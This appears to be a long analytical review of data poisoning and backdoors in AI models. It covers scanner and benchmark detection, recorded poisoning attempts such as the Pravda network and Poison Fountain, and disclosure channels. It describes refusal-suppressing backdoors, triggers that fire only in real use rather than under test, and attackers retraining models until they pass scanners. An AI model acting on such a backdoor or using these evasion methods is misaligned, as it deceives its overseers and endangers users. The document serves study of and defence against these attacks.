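Tests of a model's weights look for unusual patterns that poisoning may have left. Much of this work compares the suspect model with a matched clean one, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to clear a model without such a comparison. In a blind test, a scanner correctly identified all three backdoored models but labelled all five clean ones suspicious, because it found anomalies in them but no harmful action. The researchers had put the backdoors directly into the weights, so the result is better evidence about false alarms than about detecting poisoned data.

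Benchmark scores are easier to check. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean ones on four standard tests, and the average scores of the two groups were within about 2.5% of each other. Scores on TruthfulQA, which measures how often a model repeats common falsehoods, changed by up to 10%. Backdoors that stopped the model from refusing requests lowered the TruthfulQA scores, while those that made the model negative raised them.

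They suggest that developers could use such shifts to spot tampering, but they measured the shifts against matched clean models, which the tester they imagine doesn't have. A developer could instead compare against the model's score from before fine-tuning, though clean fine-tuning can also change the score. Normal scores don't rule out poisoning either, since the models poisoned with medical misinformation did about as well as clean ones on medical benchmarks.

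A large abnormality is still good reason to hold back a model, even if the tester doesn't know its trigger or whether it has one. In one 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor designed to suppress refusals, adding the median random token produced harmful answers to 53% of the prompts. Some of the larger models with this kind of backdoor also answered many harmful requests with no added text. The rate was 23% for the strongest backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% for the strongest in a 12-billion-parameter model. The cause of such behavior might be careless fine-tuning, but the model would be unsafe to release either way.

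### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1% of the models a company checks have a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner caught 87.8% of the fixed-response backdoors in its tests. If every backdoor were of that kind and the scanner never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce the chance that a model is backdoored from 1% to about 0.12%. If half of the backdoors were of kinds the scanner could not detect, a clean result would reduce the chance only to about 0.56%.

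Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth, because researchers test scanners mainly on backdoors they planted themselves with familiar methods. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation, such as being in real use rather than under test. Checking a list of tokens or searching for a repeated phrase is unlikely to reveal such a trigger.

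How much a clean scan means also depends on who might have planted the backdoor. Someone who uploads a finished model can run the published scanners on it first and keep retraining until it passes. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger, which would make a partly reconstructed trigger useless. Someone who plants web pages can't check the developer's model in advance, so they would have a harder time making sure it passes. But poison from the web may make up a tiny part of the training data, and the scanners have had little testing on models poisoned that way.

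## Poisoning attempts on record and the catalogues that track them

Scanning a model or its data rarely shows whether anyone is trying to poison it. Some people have tried openly, and others have left traces that outsiders can study. Reports about these cases often merge four separate claims: someone tried to poison a model, the material entered a training set, it changed a model, and the change harmed someone.

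Different claims about a poisoning incident need different evidence. A public statement by the people responsible can establish that they made an attempt. To show that the material entered a training set, someone has to find it in the data. To show that it changed a model, someone has to compare that model with a similar one trained without the material, or trace the behaviour to the material in some other way. A claim of harm also needs evidence that someone relied on the changed model and was harmed as a result.

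| Case | Attempt | Entry into a training set | Changed model | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network (pro-Russian websites) | Likely, but the intent is an inference | Pages found in Common Crawl | Not shown by audits of chatbots | Not shown |
| Poison Fountain (protest project) | Openly declared | 14 documents found in Common Crawl | Not shown | Not shown |
| Nepenthes (trap for web crawlers) | Mainly meant to waste crawlers' time | One page found in FineWeb | Not shown | Not shown |
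| Nightshade (tool for artists) | Openly declared | Not shown | Only in laboratory tests | Not shown |

Developers filter Common Crawl heavily before training, so finding a page there stops just short of showing entry.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). About 40 of the sites are in Russian and have addresses that refer to regions of Ukraine. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reports that the network started in April 2022 and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

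The evidence that the network's operators want to influence chatbots is circumstantial. Meduza (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argued in February 2025 that manipulating AI was probably the network's main goal, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". One reason to think so is that the sites have few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. But in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the project's staff wrote only of "potential intent".

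The best-known audit came from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that someone in Russian propaganda circles had the idea of influencing AI, but not that he spoke for the network.

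NewsGuard's testers asked chatbots about 15 false stories, using three styles of prompt, and collected 450 answers. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave no clear answer in 18.2%.

A chatbot can repeat a false story it never trained on, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Like prompt injection, reading a page this way doesn't change the model. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which fits web search, although they also mentioned web crawlers. Meduza nonetheless ran the story under a headline about flooded training data.

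An auditor could test whether a false story came from training or from web search by asking the chatbot the same questions with search turned off. If it still told the story, it probably learned it in training. But the Pravda sites copy their stories from elsewhere, so the model might have learned it from the outlet that first published it.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed that grooming explained the results. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a site in the network. Almost all of those 34 came from Copilot, and only four used the link to support a false claim.

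Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure Pravda stories, and three concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the citations, the prompts matching obscure stories produced the other 20, and the prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The team attributes the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reputable sources have covered so little that a search returns whatever exists.

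This explanation fits Copilot's citations well but is less convincing as an argument against poisoned training data. A model should also learn a false claim more easily during training when there is little accurate text to contradict it, so both explanations predict trouble with obscure subjects. The two can also work together, since *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) notes that hostile states may deliberately target data voids. Alyukov and colleagues think the Pravda network is unlikely to be doing this, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

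The gap between 33% and 5% is hard to interpret because the studies used different questions. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, did not publish all of them, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard did have a separate category for flagged claims, so whether the last complaint is right depends on how it classified individual answers, which outsiders can't check without its coding scheme. The study by Alyukov and colleagues also has a weakness, since its 416 answers are repeated responses to just 13 prompts.

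NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a figure of 24% for May. This includes chatbots that failed to respond as well as those that repeated a claim, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 33%. The nearest equivalent from the first audit is about 52%, so the improvement may be larger than it looks if the May questions were equally difficult.

Pravda material can also reach training data through more reputable websites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that the network is linked in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that X users add to posts. A developer that blocked every Pravda address would still collect a Wikipedia article that relied on a Pravda page.

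The same group's 2026 audit, described earlier, found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, so crawlers do collect them. Chatbots also sometimes repeat the network's claims, but neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov's team traced a chatbot's false answer to its training data. This was probably a poisoning attempt, but the evidence does not show that the pages changed a model.

### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

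The Pravda network apparently aims to influence people through chatbots, while Poison Fountain, which attracted attention in January 2026, is meant to damage the models themselves. According to Futurism, Poison Fountain's anonymous organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. An anonymous participant told The Register, a technology news site, that the organisers work for major US AI companies.

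Website owners who take part direct crawlers to a service that generates new text and code for each request. The results look normal but often contain mistakes. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322. They found errors in 68% of the sample, such as invented facts, misused software functions and code with its logic reversed.

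The team ran the output through reconstructions of published data filters. The filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the project's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. StarCoder2's builders take code from repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code to one.

Results for text varied much more. The filters for the C4 dataset kept 50.8% of the poisoned text, those for FineWeb kept 13.0%, and those for DCLM kept 0.1%. The DCLM filters also kept only 0.2% of genuine technical documentation, so they removed the poisoned text because it was written like a manual rather than because it was wrong.

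Language models weren't reliable at spotting the errors either. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human reviewers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The three human reviewers' agreement with one another was 0.92.

Common Crawl collected 14 of Poison Fountain's documents between January and June 2026, all from the feed run by the project's own developer. An independent site that used the service did not appear in the archive. The team did not train a model on the output, so its effect on a model is unknown.

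Fourteen documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. Even 250 Poison Fountain documents might achieve little, because their errors vary, whereas the documents in the backdoor experiments all reinforced the same link between a trigger and a payload.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes projects of this kind as a growing online movement. But on Reddit, Zhang's team found that only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions discussed or reported in communities devoted to arguing about AI involved data poisoning. The team also found that Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the project's own forum. In 11 discussion threads across several communities, users claimed that the output of such tools gets past training-data filters, while in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

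Futurism's article on Poison Fountain includes no response from an AI company. It leaves open whether developers can easily remove the material.

The best evidence that a tool's pages have entered a training set involves Nepenthes, which was released in January 2025 mainly to waste crawlers' time rather than to poison models. This "crawler tarpit" traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages from the Nepenthes developer's maze in four crawls during 2025. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one of the 53 pages. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's copy to the second.

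The page is nonsense that combines baseball teams with the population of Las Vegas, yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. It counts as poisoning only if the developer also hoped to affect models, but either way it shows that text from such tools can get through a real pipeline. One page among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to have changed a model noticeably.

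Poison Fountain's documents could not have appeared in that version of FineWeb, which ends with crawls from June 2025. Someone would have to check a later dataset to find out whether any of the 14 survived filtering.

### Nightshade

Artists complain that developers train image generators on their work without permission. In *Nightshade* (2023), Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago proposed a tool to discourage this. It was meant to let copyright owners penalize companies that ignore requests not to collect their images.

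Nightshade alters an image so that it looks the same to people but resembles a different subject to a model. For example, a picture of a car might keep its accurate caption while its altered pixels train the model to associate "car" with cows. This form of poisoning needs no secret trigger, because an ordinary request for a car is enough to produce the wrong picture.

An attacker only has to outweigh the images of one subject, not the whole dataset. In a dataset of 600 million captioned images, the Nightshade team found that over 92% of the nouns it examined each appeared in less than 0.04% of captions. Each of those nouns could still have up to 240,000 images, far more than an artist could match. But models learn inefficiently from ordinary images, which vary so much that some of their effects cancel out. Nightshade's images are optimised to push the model in a consistent direction.

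In laboratory tests on SDXL, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 50 altered images had a high chance of making the model draw cows instead of cars. Attacks using simple mislabelled images needed 500 to 1,000 of them to corrupt a subject. The altered images also affected related subjects, and attacks on 250 prompts left the model unable to produce meaningful images of anything.

Ben Zhao, who led the Nightshade project, told VentureBeat that the tool was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days. A sister tool, Glaze, has almost seven million downloads, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Glaze is meant to stop someone from fine-tuning a model to imitate one artist's style, while Nightshade targets the base model that everyone uses. Download counts don't show how many altered images people posted, or whether any developer collected them.

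Developers may be able to reduce the effect of the tools artists use to protect their images. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of protection weakens when a model's trainers adapt to it or simply enlarge the images with software before training. Experts told Scientific American that such tools are not a long-term solution for artists.

OpenAI gave one of the few replies from a developer. Asked about artists' use of Glaze and Nightshade, a spokesperson avoided discussing data poisoning directly but said the company was working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level, a website for digital artists, took this as a sign that the tools work. The reply is not evidence of a successful attack, because a company could object to the tools even if they had not affected its models.

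### Malicious files in model repositories

Reports on poisoning sometimes include cases that involve no training data. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, argues that the threat "is no longer theoretical" and gives two examples. It says that in May 2026 researchers found malware in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face. Its other example is the *Nature Medicine* experiment, in which researchers poisoned their own models with medical misinformation.

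The experiment shows what poisoned data could do, but it was not a real-world attack. The Hugging Face case concerns harmful software in a repository rather than poisoned training data, and Vectra AI is only a second-hand source for it.

Malicious code and data poisoning are easy to confuse because both can arrive through the same supply chain. If a company downloads a model from a stranger, the files may contain malicious code, and the model may have been trained on poisoned data. The company can scan the files for malware and run them on an isolated machine, but neither precaution would reveal a backdoor that the model learned from poisoned text.

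### What the catalogues record

Security catalogues help developers describe an attack, but most list kinds of attack rather than confirmed events. The Pravda network's classification depends on how its pages reached the chatbot.

The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues compiled for NIST classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and by the stage at which the attack takes place. For generative AI, it separates control over training data from control over resources that a model reads while in use. A Pravda page that changed a model during training would fall under training-data control, while one that a chatbot found through web search would fall under resource control. The taxonomy does not record whether either has happened in a particular chatbot.

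OWASP's entry LLM04:2025 is more practical. It describes weaknesses and example scenarios, and recommends precautions such as tracking where data came from and vetting suppliers. A developer worried about the Pravda network could follow those precautions, but the entry does not rate the evidence about the network. The entry also mentions malware in model files, but as a risk beyond data poisoning.

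MITRE ATLAS, run by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It links them to mitigations, and Vectra AI recommends using these links as the fastest way for a company to work out what it needs to defend against. A security team concerned about the Pravda network could look up training data poisoning and find suitable defences, but it would need separate evidence that the network's pages had entered its own data.

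ATLAS also has case studies of both real incidents and exercises by researchers, so counting them would not give the number of real attacks. One of the incidents involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post abuse. The Tay case is stronger evidence of an effect than the newer cases, because the abusive posts were public. But Tay produced some of them only because users told it to repeat their words, which doesn't require learning.

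An entry in an incident database is only as reliable as its sources. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's entry on the Pravda network, *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, gives the network's size and names NewsGuard as the source of its findings. It also states as fact that the network's content enters the training data of major chatbots, which NewsGuard could not establish by auditing the chatbots' answers.

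The entry's mention of at least 207 false claims could also mislead readers into thinking that chatbots repeated all 207, although the audit tested only 15 stories. A reader who wanted to grade the case would have to consult NewsGuard and the later research that disputes its conclusions.

The AI Incident Database, another public collection, accepts alleged harms and near misses. It draws largely on press reports, so a developer that quietly removed planted pages before training would probably never appear in it. Vectra AI says that none of the surveys or analysts' reports it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens.

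### Why confirmed attacks are scarce

There is no public proof that any of the attempts described here changed a large commercial model through its training data. One reason may be that few people have looked. Carlini and colleagues searched some image datasets for earlier attacks and found none, but they could inspect only part of the data. Zhang and colleagues found no earlier measurement of what deployed text and code tools were putting into web archives.

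Developers who look for poisoned text in their data may not recognise it. Poison Fountain generates different text for each request, so developers cannot find its pages by searching for copies of a known document. Zhang's team had to identify the pages through Common Crawl's records of where they came from. Commercial crawlers do not publish such records, so outsiders cannot repeat the search on the data those crawlers collect.

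A developer with access to its own records might still keep an attack private. Announcing it could worry customers and show the attacker which pages had escaped detection. If the developer removed the poisoned pages before training, it may see no reason to mention the attack.

Known cases probably also overrepresent protest and propaganda, because some attackers seek publicity and others avoid it. Protesters want attention, so Poison Fountain's organisers explained their aims and advertised the service. Someone who had planted a working backdoor for theft or espionage would want to keep it secret.

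The absence of public cases may be weak evidence that successful poisoning is rare. Suppose attackers had successfully poisoned 20 commercial models, developers or outsiders recognised 10% of the attacks, and 20% of the recognised attacks became public. If the cases were independent, the chance that none would be public is (1 − 0.10 × 0.20)^20, or about 67%. If both rates were 50%, the chance would be about 0.3%, and the absence of public cases would be strong evidence that there had been fewer than 20 successful attacks. These rates are hypothetical. Estimating the real ones would require developers to share what they find, including failed attempts.

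## How researchers, developers and governments pass on what they find

A researcher who finds a way to poison a model can tell the developer privately, study the problem together with the developer, or publish a paper. Developers can also warn one another, and governments can issue advisories. These routes provide different amounts of detail and reach different people, so a large company may know about a weakness months before the volunteers whose dataset it affects.

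| Route | What it usually carries | Who learns first | Who may learn late or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | Enough detail to reproduce one weakness | The company or maintainer contacted | Others with the same weakness |
| Joint study | Methods and results, including unpublished ones | The organisations taking part | Everyone else, until publication |
| Public paper | Methods and results, sometimes with code | Anyone who follows the research, including attackers | People who build datasets but don't read security papers |
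| Exchange among developers | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Members of the group | Small developers, academics and dataset maintainers |
| Official advisory | General warnings and precautions | Organisations that follow government advice | Anyone who needs technical detail |

Small developers rely mostly on papers and advisories. The papers have the detail they need, but attackers can read them on the same day. Volunteer dataset maintainers also depend on these sources unless someone writes to them directly, as Carlini and colleagues did before publishing in 2023.

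### How coordinated disclosure normally works

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a weakness tells the affected company privately and gives it time to act before publishing. The practice comes from software security, where *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) is a standard reference.

Suppose a researcher finds that a photo-sharing app lets strangers read private messages. The process usually goes like this:

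1. The researcher confirms the fault and writes down how to reproduce it.
2. She sends the report to the company. If she can't find a contact, or several companies have the same fault, a coordination centre can pass the report on.
3. The company reproduces the fault and decides how serious it is.
4. The two sides agree on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report.
5. The company writes a patch and releases it.
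6. The researcher and the company publish the details, usually with an identifying number, so that users can check whether they have installed the patch.

The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and the patch gives users something to do when the details come out.

### Why poisoning fits this process badly

Graf and colleagues found that planted comments can get through the filters of an open training dataset. A researcher with a finding like this could report it to the websites that host the comments, the makers of WordPress, Common Crawl, the dataset's maintainers, or every company that trains on web text. None of them has a faulty product in the usual sense, and each could reasonably expect one of the others to act.

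Developers often don't control the weak points that put their models at risk. In the 2023 work on web datasets, these were lapsed domains, a free download program and Wikipedia's snapshot schedule. A developer can protect its own copy of the data, but it can't fix these problems for everyone else.

Many applications run on another company's model. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a study of AI companies' reporting policies, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out that a researcher who wants to report a problem may not know which company built the underlying model. They recommend that application companies either forward such reports to the model's developer or name the models they use.

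Researchers also have difficulty proving that a commercial developer's training data contains poisoned text, because they can't see the data. They could plant poisoned text themselves and test the company's next model, but that would be an attack. Without a demonstration, they can only report that the data might contain poisoned text, and they may never find out whether it did.

A developer may not be able to patch a model that poisoned data has already changed. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI's explanation that problems in a model's behaviour are not weaknesses "that can be fixed directly". The developer might have to remove the data and train again, which is slow and expensive for a large model, so a 90-day deadline may be unrealistic. People who downloaded an open model would still have the poisoned copy.

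Fixing the original vulnerability doesn't clean the data that people have already collected. If Wikimedia made its snapshots harder to poison, developers would still have the old ones on their disks.

Some weaknesses can be reported and fixed in the usual way. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models runs the service itself, so a researcher can demonstrate a fault in it and the company can change its checks.

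### Two disclosures on record

Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) described a weakness of this kind in *No, of course I can!*. They told OpenAI about it on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal security report on 23 January. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness and awarded a bounty on 21 February, 35 days after the first contact. They also told Anthropic, and both companies confirmed that they understood the weakness and gave permission to publish.

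Kazdan and colleagues call their method data poisoning, but it is closer to fine-tuning circumvention, because the customer who trains the model wants the result. The case is still useful as a record, with dates, of how a company handled a report about harmful training data, though the companies' statements don't mention a fix. Other companies with fine-tuning services had to learn of the weakness from the paper, which the team said it was publishing partly to warn them.

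The other record concerns poisoning in the strict sense. In *Rapid Poison* (June 2026), Huang, Chang and colleagues described a weakness in a method for updating the classifiers that screen requests to AI models. Before publishing, they told the parties they thought the weakness might directly affect, and received approval. They don't name those parties or give dates, so an outsider can't work out how long anyone had to respond.

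Huang and colleagues say they gave enough detail for researchers to understand the weakness, but no "operational recipe". But the paper's first page links to the project's code, so how much they withheld in practice depends on what the code contains.

Both teams published with approval from companies they had warned. In ordinary disclosure, researchers don't need approval and can publish when the deadline passes. If a company persuaded researchers to drop a paper, there would be no published disclosure statement, so these two cases aren't evidence of how often companies object.

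### What 264 companies accept

A researcher who wants to report a weakness privately needs somewhere to send it. Piao and colleagues selected 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, and through search engines.

Researchers found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% offered payment for valid reports, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) explicitly addressed AI weaknesses. The researchers then sorted the companies by how they treated reports of these weaknesses.

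| Profile | Companies | Share | Treatment of AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Explains which reports it accepts or where to send them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Has a reporting channel but doesn't mention AI weaknesses |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Has no channel or refuses AI reports |

"Restrictive" is a harsh name for the last group, because 96 of its 103 members had no reporting channel and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI.

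Companies mentioned data poisoning only seven times in their policies, six times to say they would accept reports about it and once to say they would not. Piao and colleagues treat acceptance rates above 80% as a sign that companies take this kind of weakness seriously. That may be true of the companies that mention poisoning, but they make up less than 3% of the sample.

A company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report of an AI weakness. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has fixed AI weaknesses that its policy didn't cover. Another 49 companies with no mention of AI in their policies take reports through outside platforms. Two of the largest platforms, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, have adopted OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, which includes data poisoning. A researcher using either one can therefore label a report as data poisoning but still not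 know whether the company will consider it.

The companies that build the models did better than average. Only 8% had no channel, and 48% addressed AI weaknesses. Among companies that sell data science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Their customers may use these platforms to train their own models, so the lack of a channel could leave many small developers without a warning.

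The sample consisted of companies with significant AI products. It did not include volunteer groups that publish datasets, so these figures don't show how easily a researcher could reach those groups.

Policies were changing quickly when the study ended. The team counted 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025. At least 20 companies made such changes in 2024, and more than 15 did in the first eight months of 2025, including seven that addressed AI weaknesses for the first time.

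At the time of the study, OpenAI told people to report problems with model behaviour through a separate channel that paid nothing. Its *Safety Bug Bounty*, which opened in March 2026, covers some of these problems, such as text from an attacker that takes over a user's agent at least half the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, the programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI also runs private bounty campaigns.

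A backdoor that made an agent do something harmful might qualify under the programme's broader category for harmful actions by agents. But the person reporting it would probably need to know the trigger. Someone who saw an agent misbehave once but couldn't reproduce it would have little to submit.

### Joint studies, fellowships and changes of employer

Researchers who work at or with a company can tell it directly what they find. For the 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic worked with the UK AI Security Institute and outside researchers, including members of OATML, a machine-learning group at the University of Oxford. All of them could learn from the experiments before the results were published.

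Participants in a joint study can learn more than they would from a private report. The developer's staff see which attempts failed and how sensitive the results are to training settings, and they can ask for another experiment. A government institute that takes part gains direct experience instead of relying on a company's summary. But everyone else has to wait until the participants decide to publish.

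Anthropic also reaches outside researchers through its fellowship programme. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, has four Anthropic fellows and four Anthropic employees as authors. Three of the fellows also list universities as affiliations (Berkeley, Illinois and University College London), and the fourth lists the company Deeptune. Three of the employees supervised the work.

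Two of those employees, Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Jagielski, had listed Google DeepMind as their employer in the 2023 paper on web datasets. Carlini and Javier Rando, another supervisor of the 2026 paper, were both authors of the 2025 joint study.

A researcher who moves to a competitor presumably can't reveal confidential details of the old employer's data, but can bring a sense of which attacks are practical and which defences aren't worth trying. Researchers who study attacks may also work for a developer that uses the defences they test. Huang and colleagues' paper attacks a method that, it says, Anthropic's safeguards use, and its first author lists affiliations with both Princeton and Anthropic.

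These connections make it very likely that people at Anthropic understand poisoning well, but they don't show that Anthropic changed how it prepares Claude's training data.

Most small developers can't afford to recruit such researchers or fund fellowships, so they have to wait for the paper and any code that comes with it. The 2026 team published its code, so a small developer could study the experiments in detail. Repeating them would be harder, since the team trained each of its models on 100 billion tokens.

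### What the largest developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories:

- weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, with data poisoning as an example
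- threats, such as likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

A finding about poisoning could be a weakness, such as a new way to get text past data filters, or information about a threat, such as a list of websites that someone had set up to plant text. Such a list could be more useful to other developers than a description of a method for evading filters, because they could search their own data for the addresses.

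The agreement also restricts how members may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. One is improving defences against known attacks, and data poisoning is again among the examples. Members may also use the information to look for weaknesses in their own systems, test models or prepare for incidents.

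It is unclear how much the Frontier Model Forum's members have shared about data poisoning. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security weaknesses. It listed data poisoning among the subjects they could share information about, but gave no example of a poisoning report. The exchange is confidential, so members may have shared reports that the update didn't mention.

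Confidentiality probably makes members more willing to share, but it could cause problems when the vulnerability is in something outsiders maintain. If Meta told the other members that an attacker had bought domains listed in a public image dataset, all six companies could protect themselves, but the volunteers who maintain the dataset and everyone else who downloads it would remain exposed until somebody warned them. The members would need to agree on when to warn outsiders.

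The forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other companies that build advanced models. It also plans to set up channels with governments and other interested parties as needed. Small developers and dataset maintainers might eventually benefit, but they are not among the first it plans to include.

### What governments receive and send out

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tests AI models for risks to national security and public safety. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it models before release, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations and also tests models after release.

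Gold's account of the agreements mentions models but not training data. If the centre receives only the finished models, it can't search the training data for planted text, and testing a model is an unreliable way to find a backdoor. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the centre also has fewer technical staff and less computing power than the companies it evaluates.

A US group announced in July 2026 brings AI developers together with organisations such as hospitals, banks and energy companies. CNA's *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that they will share weaknesses that AI systems find in the organisations' software. The group includes developers of open models, so it reaches beyond the Frontier Model Forum's members, but poisoned training data is not its subject.

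Governments also issue public warnings. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published what Muncaster (2026) described in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* as a rare call to action on AI threats. Such a warning can reach a small company that belongs to no industry group. But it has to be general because it is meant for every organisation, and a dataset maintainer would need much more specific advice about hashes or snapshots.

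### Whether reporting duties could cover poisoning

Legally required reporting is different from voluntary sharing. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority, usually given because an event meets a legal definition. Whether a developer has to report poisoning therefore depends on how the law defines an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that found and removed 250 planted documents before training would therefore have no serious incident to report.

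If a poisoned model contributed to someone's death, the developer might have to report the death without knowing that poisoning was involved. The authority would learn of the poisoning only if an investigation traced the model's behaviour to its training data. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can force companies to report before they have found the cause, and this would be a particular problem with poisoning.

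The forum recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs. It also argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. Its members benefit from narrow legal duties. Even so, the concern is reasonable for poisoning, because a developer that had to file a formal report on every suspicious web page might stop looking for such pages.

When sharing is voluntary, each company decides what others need to know. A law could instead require developers to report confirmed attempts to poison a model, even if the attempts caused no harm. The law would have to define "confirmed" carefully, because propaganda, joke pages and ordinary errors can look like deliberate poisoning.

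### Proposals for a shared reporting system

Researchers have been trying to adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI for several years. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a 2021 working paper, listed data poisoning among the attacks AI systems are vulnerable to, and argued that existing policies for software could help organisations understand their weaknesses. In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued that flaws in AI models differ enough from those in software to need their own process, and proposed one called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

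In 2025, Longpre and colleagues joined calls for shared flaw reporting. Piao and colleagues summarise the demands as standard reports, legal protection for researchers, and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Legal protection matters because testing a company's system without permission can be illegal. Among policies that mentioned AI, 67% promised researchers some legal protection, compared with 18% of other policies.

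A relay that passes reports to everyone affected would help most with poisoning, because the researcher wouldn't have to work out who needs to know. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes an existing part of such a relay, FLARE-AI, which takes reports of AI flaws and can send them to the university's long-established coordination centre for software weaknesses. Experts there review each report and, if it seems justified, arrange disclosure to the affected developers, suppliers and companies that build the model into their products.

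If a researcher reported the comment problem through FLARE-AI, the centre could contact several dataset builders and model developers at once. But it would have to ask each company whether it had trained on planted comments, and the company could decline to answer.

In August 2026, an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which focuses on what companies discover themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the draft provides for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to affected organisations, and reviews that extend to a system's suppliers. It would apply to open and proprietary systems.

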